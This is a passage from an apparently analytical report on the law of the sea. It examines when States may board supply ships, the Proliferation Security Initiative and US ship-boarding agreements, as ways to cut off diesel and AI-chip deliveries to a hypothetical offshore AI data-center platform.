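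The right of visit does not extend to ships with sovereign immunity. Under Article 95, a warship on the high seas is immune from the jurisdiction of every State except its own. Article 96 gives the same protection to ships that a State owns or operates and uses only for government non-commercial service. If a navy sent one of its tankers to refuel the platform in peacetime, other States could not board it, whatever they suspected.

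State ownership alone does not make a supply ship immune from boarding. A national oil company's tanker that sells diesel to the platform is trading, so a foreign warship may visit it on the same grounds as any private ship. A government could try to avoid this by having a naval supply ship deliver the fuel free of charge. It is arguable whether that counts as non-commercial service when the customer runs a business, though few captains would want to board another country's naval vessel. If the supply ship has a naval crew and a commissioned officer in command, it is probably a warship, and Article 95 gives warships immunity even if their service is commercial.

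A merchant ship does not share its naval escort's immunity, but the escort makes boarding more dangerous. A friendly government could offer an escort without taking over the deliveries itself.

### How a ship comes to have no nationality

Just Security's analysis of the *Skipper* describes three ways a ship can end up without a nationality. The most common is that it has no valid registration. Owners of sanctioned tankers often claim the flag of a small country that has never registered the ship, or keep using a flag after the registry has removed the ship.

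A ship can also be stateless because other countries do not recognise the entity whose flag it flies. In 1946 a British warship intercepted the *Asya* off Palestine. The ship flew no flag at first, then a Turkish one, and finally the Zionist flag, two years before Israel declared independence. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British-ruled territories, held that the *Asya* was stateless. A supply ship flying the flag of a self-declared data-center nation would also be stateless.

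The remaining basis for boarding is Article 92, under which a ship that switches between two or more flags for convenience cannot claim any of them, and other States may treat it as stateless. Commentary in Just Security argues that this should include a ship that flies one flag but transmits another nationality on its automatic identification system, which reports a ship's name and position by radio. This reading is reasonable, but a court might treat a false radio signal only as evidence of a false flag.

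Poor supervision by the flag State does not make a ship stateless. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and State, but ITLOS held in *Saiga*, and again in *Virginia G*, that other States cannot refuse to recognise a registration because the link looks weak. Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski, in *Interceptions in the high seas*, consider a newer argument that a flag State unwilling to control its ships loses the right to exclude others. They answer that such unwillingness may justify action by a port State but is not among the grounds for boarding in Article 110. An operator could therefore register its tankers in a lax registry and keep the flag's protection.

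### What a State may do with a stateless ship

The argument for wide powers is that if nobody had jurisdiction over an unregistered ship, its crew could do as they liked. Human Rights at Sea's *Stateless Vessels* (2021) calls this the "Any State" theory, because it lets any State take the place of the missing flag State. The United States treats a stateless ship much as if it were American. In *United States v. Marino-Garcia*, a 1982 drug case, a federal appeals court called such ships "international pariahs" with no right to navigate freely. On this view, the US Coast Guard could seize a stateless tanker on its way to the platform for breaking any American law that covers the delivery.

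Under the rival "Nexus State" theory, statelessness removes the flag State's exclusive authority but creates no new power. The boarding State still needs some other link to the ship, such as the nationality of its owner or crew. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues list several leading law-of-the-sea scholars who require such a link. One of them, Papastavridis, accepts that a warship may escort the ship to port, but only to find out the status of the vessel and the people aboard.

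Earlier European operations against migrant smugglers faced the same problem. *Seizing Stateless Smuggling Vessels on the Mediterranean High Seas* finds that neither UNCLOS nor the UN protocol on migrant smuggling gave the European Union a strong basis for seizing stateless boats outside territorial waters, though the protocol's loose wording made it possible to argue otherwise. Some governments take a middle course and apply only rules about the ship itself, such as those on seaworthiness, crew safety or fishing.

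The concern that no law would apply to a stateless ship is a good reason to let some State act, but it does not show that every State may apply all its laws. The home countries of the people aboard can still prosecute them. The "Nexus State" theory also has a practical weakness, because the countries with a link may have no warship nearby and no interest in sending one. Just Security's second analysis concludes that State practice is too divided to produce a single rule and that both positions remain legally supportable. A State that seizes a stateless supply ship therefore has a legal defense, but it might not succeed.

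### Tanker boardings in 2025 and 2026

The United States began seizing tankers linked to Venezuela on 10 December 2025, when its forces boarded the *Skipper* by helicopter. The ship was flying Guyana's flag, but Guyana's maritime authority said it was not registered there. The US government publicly relied on a federal warrant based on its sanctions against Venezuelan and Iranian oil. It also told Guyana that the flag was false, which suggests it had Article 110 in mind. Venezuela called the seizure piracy, but a warship acting on its government's orders does not commit piracy in law.

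Just Security's contributors consider the boarding lawful but the seizure of the ship and cargo contentious, because the Security Council had not authorised the sanctions. On 4 December 2026, a US federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit for permanent forfeiture of the ship and its oil, according to *Setback for Trump in U.S. Court Over Skipper Oil Tanker* (Morales, 2026). The dismissal shows that a government can take control of a ship at sea without gaining ownership of its cargo, but it does not decide whether the boarding was lawful under international law.

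The *Centuries*, seized ten days after the *Skipper*, had a valid Panamanian registration and was not on the US sanctions list. The Maritime Executive's *China Protests U.S. Seizures of Venezuela-Linked Tankers* (2025) reports that the United States obtained Panama's permission before boarding. Panama's foreign minister said the ship had switched off its transponder, changed its name and broken Panamanian rules while loading. China, where the oil was going, accused the United States of "unilateralism and bullying". China's objection to the sanctions did not affect Panama's consent, because the right to refuse the boarding belonged to Panama, not to the buyer of the cargo.

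On 7 January 2026, the United States seized two more tankers whose legal positions were very different. It described the *M Sophia* as stateless, and Baird Maritime's *Panama says it canceled flag of US-seized oil tanker a year ago* (2026) confirms that Panama had cancelled the ship's registration in January 2025. The other, the *Bella 1*, had escaped a boarding attempt in the Caribbean in December while falsely claiming Guyana's flag. During the chase across the Atlantic, its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and the ship became the *Marinera*. Russia said it had issued a temporary permit on 24 December. By 1 January the ship was on the Russian register, and Russia asked the United States to call off the pursuit and sent a naval escort.

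American forces boarded the ship anyway, south of Iceland, with British surveillance support. The White House said it deemed the ship stateless after it had flown a false flag, and Britain gave the same justification. Russia replied that no State may use force against a ship properly registered in another State.

McLaughlin, in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, finds the seizure difficult to defend on the public facts. Article 92 forbids changing flags during a voyage except in a real change of registry, and under the ITLOS rulings a foreign government cannot reject a registration because it looks like a flag of rescue. The two-flags rule adds little support because the United States never said which second State still had the ship registered. McLaughlin accepts that confidential dealings with Russia, or evidence not yet public, could change this assessment. Deligiannis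 Virvos and colleagues call the seizure illegal. The US government sold the ship for scrap under a court order, as MarineLink's *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap* (2026) reports. Its Russian owner was still contesting the sale in November, when the tanker reached Bangladesh for demolition, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026).

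In June 2026, American forces boarded the *Davina* about 20 miles off Sri Lanka. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Forces Board Sanctioned Stateless Tanker Carrying Iranian Oil*, the ship had falsely claimed registration in Palau and later in Curaçao, and it held 1.9 million barrels of Iranian crude. This time the US military named its legal ground, calling the operation a "right-of-visit boarding" of a stateless vessel. The *Davina* was the third stateless tanker that the same US command had reported seizing since mid-April, according to the article, which mentions no objection from any government. The United States was at war with Iran and blockading its ports, but the tanker had left the Gulf before the blockade began. The case is weaker evidence of what States accept in peacetime, because other governments may have seen the boarding as part of the war.

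The European Union has used the right of visit more cautiously. Operation Irini, an EU naval mission set up to enforce the arms embargo on Libya, gained authority in March 2026 to board ships for flag checks under Article 110. It first did so on 11 May, and the EU announced the wider campaign in June. The Maritime Executive's *EU Inspects Sanctioned Tanker as It Increases Pressure on Shadow Fleet* lists four tankers boarded by late July. The *Nelsa*, *Oneiroi* and *Sandhya* claimed Cameroon's flag. The *South Star* had also claimed it, falsely according to ship databases, and had apparently moved to Equatorial Guinea's register in June. The boarding teams inspected documents, collected information for the EU authorities and let every ship go. The *Oneiroi*, boarded on 1 June, was in Port Said four days later, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Commences Mediterranean Dark Fleet Stop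 and Search Operations*. The reports mention no protest from a flag State.

On 12 October 2026, the French navy boarded the *DF Peak*, a tanker claiming Benin's flag, about 450 nautical miles south of the French island of Réunion. A military spokesman said the navy boarded the ship because of doubts about its flag, and a public prosecutor then had it taken to Réunion. gCaptain's *France Seizes Another 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker; Russia Decries 'Piracy'* (2026) reports that the Russian embassy objected and was trying to find out whether any of the crew were Russian. Russia had no claim as flag State, because the ship was not sailing under its flag.

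French officials confirmed that the *DF Peak* had no valid registration and took its Chinese captain into custody. The owner was convicted of failing to prove the ship's nationality, paid a $1 million fine and got the ship back after six weeks (The Maritime Executive, *France Releases Stateless Tanker DF Peak After $1M Fine*, 2026). The offence falls under the French Transport Code (The Brussels Times, *Suspected Russian ghost tanker to be released, owner fined*, 2026). Earlier in the year, France had fined the owners of two other tankers, the *Deyna* and the *Tagor*, and released the ships (Duane Morris, *detained shadow fleet oil tanker's owner fined $1m in La Réunion*).

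The French method combines elements of both theories. France applied its own criminal law to a Hong Kong-owned ship far outside French waters, which is hard to justify if the boarding State needs a separate link. But that law concerned the ship's missing nationality, and France did not use the boarding to enforce oil sanctions. Other governments may find this approach easier to accept than the permanent confiscation the United States sought.

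### Supply ships with valid and false flags

A properly flagged supply ship keeps its protection from boarding without consent in all of this practice except the seizures that Russia disputes. The boarding of the *Centuries* supports the ordinary rule, because the United States got Panama's consent first. The seizure of the *Marinera* shows that a powerful navy might ignore a late registration. But one seizure over the flag State's protest does not create a new right, because customary law requires general practice that States accept as lawful.

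The operator of an AI platform should also find it easier than a sanctions breaker to stay within the rules. Owners use false flags largely because reputable registries will not keep their ships, but diesel for a data center is an ordinary cargo that many validly registered tankers can carry.

A State that wanted to cut off the platform could sanction the tankers. The sanctions would not themselves give it a right to board foreign ships, but they might lead Panama to remove the tankers from its register. The *Skipper* was reportedly removed from Guyana's register soon after the United States sanctioned it in 2022. Once a tanker was off Panama's register, any warship could board it as stateless unless the owner had registered it in another country.

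The owner might quickly find a new flag. More than 40 tankers from the shadow fleet, the ageing ships that carry sanctioned oil, joined Russia's register between June 2025 and the *Marinera* seizure, according to RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent*. The *Sandhya*, which the EU had boarded and released in June, was under the Russian flag by July. A platform with reliable support from one government could keep its tankers registered even if Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands all refused them.

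If a supply ship arrives under a false flag, the boarding itself has a firm legal basis. How much fuel the platform loses depends on what the boarding State does next. An EU-style check would delay the delivery by a few hours or days. The *DF Peak* was out of service for about six weeks, slightly longer than one delivery of diesel would last the platform. In a similar detention, the operator could lose a full delivery unless it had spare fuel or another tanker.

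To keep the diesel permanently, a State would need a domestic law that covers the delivery, and either acceptance of the "Any State" theory or a separate link to the ship. The United States could invoke sanctions laws against Venezuelan and Iranian oil, but still lost its forfeiture claim over the *Skipper* at first instance. A State with no law against supplying AI platforms could charge the owner with little beyond the false flag. A $1 million fine might discourage a tanker owner who earns a modest fee for each delivery, but it would be a small extra cost for someone shipping 24,000 AI chips.

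## The Proliferation Security Initiative and its record

Members of the PSI promise to use their existing powers against shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD), missiles and related goods. The initiative grew out of the *So San* case of 2002. Governments that want to keep AI chips away from an offshore platform may be tempted to copy it, because States can join without a treaty and 116 have done so.

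### The *So San*

On 9 December 2002, after a tip from American intelligence, the Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reported that the ship flew no flag and that its name and signs of nationality were obscured. The captain refused to stop, so Spanish forces fired warning shots and boarded by helicopter and launch, according to VOA's *Spain Gives Details of Sosan Capture* (2002). Under sacks of cement they found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and 23 containers of nitric acid, which rocket engines use to burn fuel.

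Accounts of the ship's nationality differ. Ahlström (2005), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, writes that it was registered in Cambodia. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) calls it North Korean-flagged but adds that the boarding was legal because North Korea's registry had no ship of that name. Whichever is right, the ship hid its identity, so the Spanish navy had reasonable grounds to suspect that it was stateless.

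Spain handed the ship to the United States, which began escorting it towards the American base on Diego Garcia. Yemen then protested that it had bought the missiles and wanted them delivered. On 11 December, the United States let the ship go. The White House said it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the cargo, because no rule of international law prohibited Yemen from accepting missiles from North Korea. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded compensation.

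Not everyone accepted the American explanation. Spanish officials apparently believed they could hold the missiles because the cargo manifest did not list them. Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair* reports that several experts believed the ship had broken various laws, and that the United States would almost certainly have found a technical reason to confiscate the missiles if the buyer had been Iran. Yemen was helping the United States against al-Qaeda at the time, so the release may have been as much a political choice as a legal one. Even under the American view of stateless ships, a lawful seizure would have required a US law covering missiles shipped between two foreign countries.

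### The Statement of Interdiction Principles

President George W. Bush announced the PSI in Kraków on 31 May 2003. He said that States needed "the means and authority" to seize weapons in transit, and spoke of new agreements to search ships and planes. Eleven countries, among them Spain, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States, met in Madrid two weeks later. At their second meeting, in July, they stressed that they would act within existing law. Ahlström describes this as a shift in emphasis from changing the law to working out what it already allowed.

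The eleven issued their founding text in Paris that September. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018), as the group's website now publishes it, participants make four commitments:

- To take effective measures, alone or together, against shipments of WMD, their delivery systems and "related materials" to and from States and groups "of proliferation concern". The participants involved in each case decide who is of concern, by asking who is trying to develop, acquire or transfer such weapons.
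- To share information quickly, keep each other's secrets and set aside resources for interdiction.
- To review their national laws and strengthen them where necessary, and to work to strengthen international law. Ahlström points out that this commits them to an effort but not to a result.
- To take six specific actions, so far as national and international law permit.

| Specific action | Power it relies on | Main limit |
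|---|---|---|
| Refuse to carry the cargo, and stop people under their jurisdiction from carrying it | Authority over their own territory, ships and nationals | A ban on private carriers needs a domestic law that defines the goods |
| Board and search their own flagged ships, and seize the cargo | Flag State jurisdiction | Does not apply inside another State's territorial sea |
| "Seriously consider" letting other States board their flagged ships | Flag State consent | They can refuse |
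| Stop and search suspect ships in their internal waters, territorial sea or contiguous zone, and set conditions for entering or leaving port | Coastal State powers | Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea |
| Make suspect aircraft land, or refuse them passage | Sovereignty over airspace | They must not endanger people on civil aircraft |
| Inspect suspect cargo that changes ships or planes on their territory, and seize it | Authority over their own territory | Seizure needs a basis in domestic law |

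None of these commitments lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas without the consent of its flag State. UNCLOS allows a treaty to create such a right, but Ahlström concludes that the Statement is not a treaty, because its language shows no intention to create legal obligations. The action concerning foreign ships does not mention the high seas, and Ahlström suggests that the participants knew their legal authority there was too weak. The United States has had to sign separate boarding agreements with flag States to get their consent in advance.

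The Statement goes furthest beyond existing law in the territorial sea. Article 19 of UNCLOS lists the activities that make a ship's passage harmful, and carrying weapons parts to another country is not on the list. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the list was complete and that a ship's cargo did not affect its right to pass. A coastal State that stopped a passing freighter only because it carried centrifuge parts would therefore have a weak legal case. It would have little more legal basis in the contiguous zone, because its powers there protect its own customs and similar laws, which a ship passing through without unloading does not break.

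The PSI has no secretariat or programme budget of its own. In 2018, experts from 21 States planned its exercises, according to the Congressional Research Service. This informal structure made the PSI easy to join, but it also means that no office can require a member to act and that each government has to provide its own ships, inspectors and legal powers for an interdiction.

### The *BBC China*, from intelligence to port search

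The best-known interdiction linked to the PSI took place a month after the Paris meeting. British and American officials suspected that the *BBC China* was carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. The cargo was parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had arranged for a factory in Malaysia to make the parts. The ship, which was German-owned and flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, left Dubai with the parts aboard and passed through the Suez Canal in October 2003.

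When the ship entered the Mediterranean, the British and American governments asked Germany for help. Ahlström writes that the German authorities then asked the shipping company to divert the ship voluntarily, while the Congressional Research Service reports that the United States made the request. The company sent the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it and confiscated centrifuge equipment that the manifest did not list.

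An owner may send its own ship to another port, so no warship had to use the right of visit, and nobody needed Antigua and Barbuda's consent to board the ship at sea. In Taranto, the ship was under Italian jurisdiction, and the undeclared cargo gave officials a reason to act. Supporters of the PSI compare this method to a police officer stopping a car for a broken tail light. Officials look for any law that the ship or its cargo has broken, even if the violation has little to do with their real concern.

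The method works less well when cargo is declared accurately. In 1999, Indian officials searched the *Ku Wol San*, a North Korean freighter in an Indian port, and confiscated missile-related goods apparently bound for Pakistan. They later said they would not have seized the goods if the ship had declared them properly. A company sending AI racks to an offshore platform could declare them as computer servers. Inspectors would then need a law against the shipment itself, such as a licensing requirement for the chips.

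Some Bush administration officials cited the *BBC China* case as a success for the PSI, while others argued that it was part of a separate operation. British and American intelligence had been investigating Khan's network since before the PSI existed, and the four governments involved were close allies that could have cooperated without it. The new commitments may have made it easier to ask Germany and Italy for help, but the case would probably have turned out much the same without them, so it is better evidence that the method can work than that the PSI was decisive.

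### The *Kang Nam* and the *Light*

In two later cases, suspicious ships went home without anyone searching them. In one, in June 2009, the US Navy followed the *Kang Nam*, a North Korean ship believed to be heading for Myanmar, until it turned back. The Security Council had just called on States to inspect suspect North Korean cargo, but boarding the ship on the high seas still required North Korea's consent, which it was unlikely to give.

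In 2011, the American destroyer *McCampbell* intercepted the *Light*, which the United States suspected of carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. The ship flew the flag of Belize, which had a boarding agreement with the United States and gave permission for a search. The North Korean crew refused to let the Americans aboard. The navy did not force its way on, and the ship returned to North Korea. A ship's nationality comes from its registration, and disobeying the flag State does not cancel it, although one argument is that the crew's defiance made the *Light* stateless.

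Stopping the ships prevented both deliveries, as intended. But nobody opened the holds, so the public cannot know whether the suspicions were correct, and the owners kept the cargo and could try again by another route.

A navy could also follow a tanker bound for the example platform. Warships have the same freedom of navigation as other ships, and following a tanker at a safe distance does not interfere with its voyage. Under the *Heroic Idun* judgment, the warship could not lawfully threaten force to turn the tanker back. Being followed might worry the tanker's owner or insurer, but it would be less likely to stop the delivery than in the North Korean cases, where the United States could also pressure the government at the destination. The platform's operator wants the fuel and is not subject to any port authority.

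### How much the PSI has stopped

In May 2005, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited the PSI with 11 interdictions in nine months. Robert Joseph, the senior State Department official for arms control, said that PSI partners had worked together to prevent transfers roughly two dozen times between April 2005 and April 2006. In July 2006 he said the PSI had helped stop more than 30 shipments, including exports to Iran's missile programme and heavy-water-related equipment for its nuclear programme.

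Outsiders cannot check these numbers because participants have a policy of not publicising interdictions, and Ahlström found none in public sources for 2004. The figures also do not show how many shipments would have got through without the PSI. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a real rise in interdictions could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended that the Defense and State departments adopt indicators to measure the initiative's results.

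Governments have good reason to keep cases secret, since publishing one can reveal an informant or show smugglers which route to avoid. But secrecy also lets governments announce their successes and stay quiet about their failures, so outsiders see a small, favourable sample and have no estimate of how many shipments got through.

There is better evidence that the PSI has made cooperation easier. Members have named contact points, practised boardings and compared their laws, and the United States had signed 11 boarding agreements by 2010. These steps do not show how many weapons the PSI has stopped, but a customs officer who has met a foreign counterpart at an exercise can probably get an answer faster when a ship is due in port the next morning.

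The PSI covers only commercial transport, so it cannot stop some transfers however well its members cooperate. In the summer of 2002, a Pakistani military aircraft reportedly collected missiles in North Korea, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the PSI could not have stopped that transfer.

### Critics and members

China, India and Indonesia have not joined the PSI. China's main objection is that interdictions might go beyond what international law authorises. In 2004 it got the word "interdict" removed from a draft Security Council resolution on WMD. According to NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, Indonesia refused Condoleezza Rice's personal request to join in March 2006, arguing that the PSI contravened UNCLOS. Its foreign minister also objected that a small group of countries had created the initiative outside any multilateral process. Three months later,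 the defence minister said that Indonesia was considering taking part case by case.

India has been less hostile in practice. It sent observers to exercises in Japan in 2007 and Singapore in 2009 but has not endorsed the Statement. Indian critics have questioned whether interdictions would be legal and warned against joining an American-led effort they saw as aimed at Iran.

PSI members reply that they act only under powers they already have, and the Statement makes every specific action subject to national and international law. This is a good answer for the high seas, because the Statement includes no right to board a foreign ship without consent. It is less convincing for the territorial sea and contiguous zone, where Ahlström finds that some of the promised actions could conflict with UNCLOS. The Statement also refers to "relevant" international law, which outsiders could read as letting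 participants choose which rules apply. Indonesia, whose islands lie along some of the world's busiest shipping routes, has reason to care which rules other States choose.

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 116 States, up from about 105 in 2018. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are all on it, so every flag State in the example has endorsed the Initiative. That would help a navy find the right official to call. Panama would still be free to refuse a boarding, since it has promised only to consider such requests, and only for WMD-related cargo.

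Russia is no longer on the list. It had doubts about stopping cargo in transit, and when it joined in May 2004 it said that actions under the PSI should be compatible with international law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative*. In October 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to an experts' meeting in Rome. Russia protested that it was a full member of the group, according to TASS's *Moscow protests Italy’s move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting*. TASS dates the suspension of Russia's participation to 2022, but the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* (2025) lists Russia as taking part until 2023. A platform's operator could therefore register its tankers in Russia, as many owners of sanctioned tankers have done, and their flag State would not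 have made even the PSI's political promises.

The initiative remains active. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries attended Pacific Shield 25 in Tokyo, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces exercised at sea, while Japanese customs officers, police and coast guards practised in Tokyo Bay. A tabletop exercise drew on a 2023 statement on the need for the PSI to address payments in cryptocurrency and "intangible technology transfers", such as sending designs electronically. New Zealand offered to host the next exercise in the series in 2026.

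### Whether AI chips are "related materials"

The Statement does not define "related materials". Ahlström points to the definition in Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004). It includes goods that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use WMD or their means of delivery, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers them or they appear on a national control list.

Advanced AI chips arguably meet both parts. The United States lists them in export control categories 3A090 and 4A090, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes, and large computers can simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an American company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million in a case the page links to Chinese military simulations of hypersonic missiles. That case involved the company's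 chip software, not AI chips, so it supports the argument only indirectly. A port State that does not control AI chips under its own law could also deny that another country's list decides the matter.

The destination is a greater obstacle, because PSI commitments apply to shipments involving States or groups that are trying to develop, acquire or transfer WMD. A company that trains a commercial AI model is doing none of these things, even if people fear that someone could later misuse the model. If intelligence showed that the operator was knowingly helping a customer to design a biological weapon, participants could reasonably treat the platform as being of proliferation concern. Doing so without such evidence would mean reading the Statement so broadly that almost any large data center could qualify.

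Diesel is even harder to fit into the definition than AI chips. It is an ordinary fuel, and the platform's need for 250 tonnes a day does not make it weapons equipment. So even if members agreed to treat AI chips as related materials, the PSI would not help stop diesel shipments, which are the platform's most regular deliveries.

Ahlström also warns against using control lists in this way. Governments wrote the lists to decide which exports need a licence, not to ban the goods, and the main WMD treaties protect trade in dual-use goods for peaceful purposes.

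### A PSI for AI chips

Governments could set up a separate initiative for AI chips rather than extend the existing one. A paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) proposes something close to this. Regional units would bring together experts from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, and customs officers from partner countries. They would share intelligence, identify risky shipments and help intercept smuggled chips. Sellers and logistics companies would also need advance approval.

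A search modelled on that of the *BBC China* might begin with a supplier reporting an unusual order for 330 racks. Investigators would trace the buyer to the platform and learn that the containers will change ships in Singapore. Singapore customs officers would then check the declared buyer and destination against the export licence. If the papers were false, or the shipper lacked a permit required by local law, the officers could hold the containers on the quay without any need for a naval boarding.

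One search could stop all 24,000 chips only if they travelled together. An operator expecting a search could split the order among several buyers and ports, or ship the racks directly from a country outside the arrangement. Smugglers can evidently move this many chips despite export controls. CNAS (2025) estimates that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The example platform would need about a sixth of that median. A shared system for tracking buyers might, however, have caught some of these shipments.

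Port searches would miss chips installed at the shipyard, and would do little to stop fuel deliveries unless members passed separate controls on diesel sales. A PSI for AI chips could therefore delay a platform's launch or upgrades, but it could not shut down a platform already running.

Such an initiative would also lack the agreed norm that supports cooperation against WMD. Treaties restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in 1992 the Security Council's president declared on its behalf that their spread threatened international peace. Even so, the law did not cover every related cargo, as the *So San* showed. AI chips, by contrast, are ordinary commercial goods that most governments want more of. If an American official asks a foreign port to hold a shipment of AI racks, the port authorities may see this as a request to enforce US trade policy.

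US export policy has been changing. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy some AI chips. The following month, a rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain older chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. A government may have good reasons to license one buyer and refuse another, but Panama or Singapore would find it easier to hold a foreign cargo under a shared rule than under a list of customers that Washington can change.

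The United States already leads Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for chips and the minerals they need, but its members have not settled their obligations to each other. Cytera, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wants partners to have clear responsibilities and quotes a critic who sees discipline for the coalition but "carve-outs for Washington". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* adds that views on China differ even within the Trump administration, and that the administration's approach will affect whether allies take part.

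An agreement on AI could supply the missing norm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used to train AI models and would track AI chips to verify compliance. Customs officers in member States could then hold an untracked shipment because it broke a rule their own government had accepted. China's participation would be especially important because it makes its own AI chips and has never joined the PSI. Until governments reach a similar agreement, a PSI for AI chips would depend on each port State's law and willingness to help.

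## Treaties that give consent to boarding in advance

As a PSI member, Panama has promised only to consider requests to board its ships. A treaty can commit it to more, because Article 110 of UNCLOS allows boardings under powers that a treaty confers. States have made such treaties to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The United States has signed ship-boarding agreements with eleven flag States, and 54 States have joined the 2005 SUA Protocol, which extends an older convention on violence against ships. Neither the agreements nor the Protocol covers an ordinary cargo of AI chips or diesel, but anyone drafting a treaty on AI chips would probably start from their wording.

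### Eleven agreements with the United States

The United States approached the biggest registries first. Liberia signed in February 2004, Panama in May and the Marshall Islands in August. Croatia, Cyprus, Belize, Malta, Mongolia and the Bahamas followed by 2008. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines signed in 2010, as did Antigua and Barbuda, whose flag the *BBC China* had flown. Panama's agreement amended an existing arrangement for searching ships suspected of carrying drugs, according to VOA's *PANAMA SHIPPING ACCORD* (2004).

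The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) shows how the procedure works. If the crew of a US destroyer suspects that a freighter flying the Marshall Islands flag is carrying centrifuge parts, the United States sends a request to the islands' Commissioner of Maritime Affairs. The request should give the ship's name, position, home port, origin and destination, and the basis for the suspicion. An officer can make the request orally and confirm it in writing afterwards.

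The Marshall Islands must acknowledge the request immediately and then has four hours to answer. If it confirms that the ship is on its register, it can let the Americans board, send its own officers to board, board jointly with the Americans, or refuse. If the ship is not on its register, the Marshall Islands can reject the ship's claim to its flag, and the Americans can then treat the ship as stateless unless another State has registered it.

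If the four hours pass without an answer, the agreement treats the United States as having permission to inspect the ship's papers, question the people aboard and search the ship. The destroyer may detain the ship or its cargo only if the search finds evidence of proliferation and the Marshall Islands authorises detention, and it must then wait for instructions. The four hours start when the request is acknowledged. An office that never acknowledged a request would be breaking the agreement, but on a literal reading the four hours would never start.

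The flag State has the first claim to jurisdiction over whatever the team finds. It can seize the cargo and prosecute the crew itself, or waive its claim and let the United States apply American law. This could solve the problem in the *So San* case, where the United States said it had no clear authority to keep the missiles, but only if the flag State cooperates. Officers may use reasonable force if the crew obstructs them. The agreement with Belize has a similar clause, though the US Navy did not force its way aboard the *Light*.

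An owner who suffers a loss from an American boarding can claim under US law, provided the ship did nothing to justify the boarding. The boarding State must make sure the master has the information needed to file a claim, but the agreement does not guarantee payment. If officers break the agreement's rules, the two governments consult about compensation.

The agreement does not cover a Marshall Islands ship that is temporarily registered in a country outside the agreement, even though the ship remains on the Marshall Islands register. This can happen when an owner leases out a ship without a crew, known as a bareboat charter, because the company chartering it can often register it temporarily in another country.

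### Silence as consent

The agreements differ in what the United States may do if the flag state does not answer a request to board. When Panama signed its agreement, the Arms Control Association reported that two hours of silence would count as consent under both that agreement and Liberia's. The *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (U.S. Department of State, 2005) adds several steps before a search. The *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (U.S. Department of State, 2008) has no clause that treats silence as consent.

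| Flag State | Time to answer | What the United States may do if it hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia and Panama | Two hours | Treat the silence as consent to board |
| Marshall Islands | Four hours from acknowledgement | Check papers, question people and search |
| Belize | Two hours from acknowledgement, though it may ask for longer | Contact Belize again; if that fails, board to check papers, and search if they show that the ship is Belizean |
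| Bahamas | Two hours from the request to confirm or deny nationality | Nothing under this procedure until the Bahamas consents |

Counting silence as consent is a smaller concession than it may appear, because a flag State can avoid the effect by keeping someone on duty to refuse requests. Big registries can do this easily. Liberia's is run by a company, LISCR, which gives consent as the State's agent, according to MarineLink. The rule matters more for a small registry with no one on duty at night. It also prevents a government that doesn't want to offend either side from ignoring the request.

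Each flag's share of the world fleet by carrying capacity roughly indicates how much shipping the agreements cover. The figures for the three largest flags come from The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), and the other two are approximate.

- Liberia 17.4%, Panama 15.2% and the Marshall Islands 12.5%: 45.1%
- Malta, the Bahamas and Cyprus: about 8%
- The other five: about 1%
- Total: about 54%

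The total would be about three points lower without the Bahamas, whose agreement the State Department still listed as not in force in 2011. Most of the tonnage is registered in the three states whose agreements treat silence as consent. The State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (August 2004) already put the share of the commercial fleet open to such boardings above 50%, but that figure included commitments from other PSI partners.

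The next largest registries, Singapore and Hong Kong, have no such agreement. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) puts the five largest registries at a combined 58% of capacity, which leaves about 13% for these two. China, Greece and Japan also have large fleets outside the agreements.

These treaties are reciprocal, so Panama could also ask to board an American ship. They give other countries no right to board, so a French frigate that meets a Panamanian freighter has to ask Panama in the ordinary way, unless France has its own treaty with Panama. The commitments are also easy to end. Belize can leave on a year's notice, and the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) allows either side to leave after 90 days.

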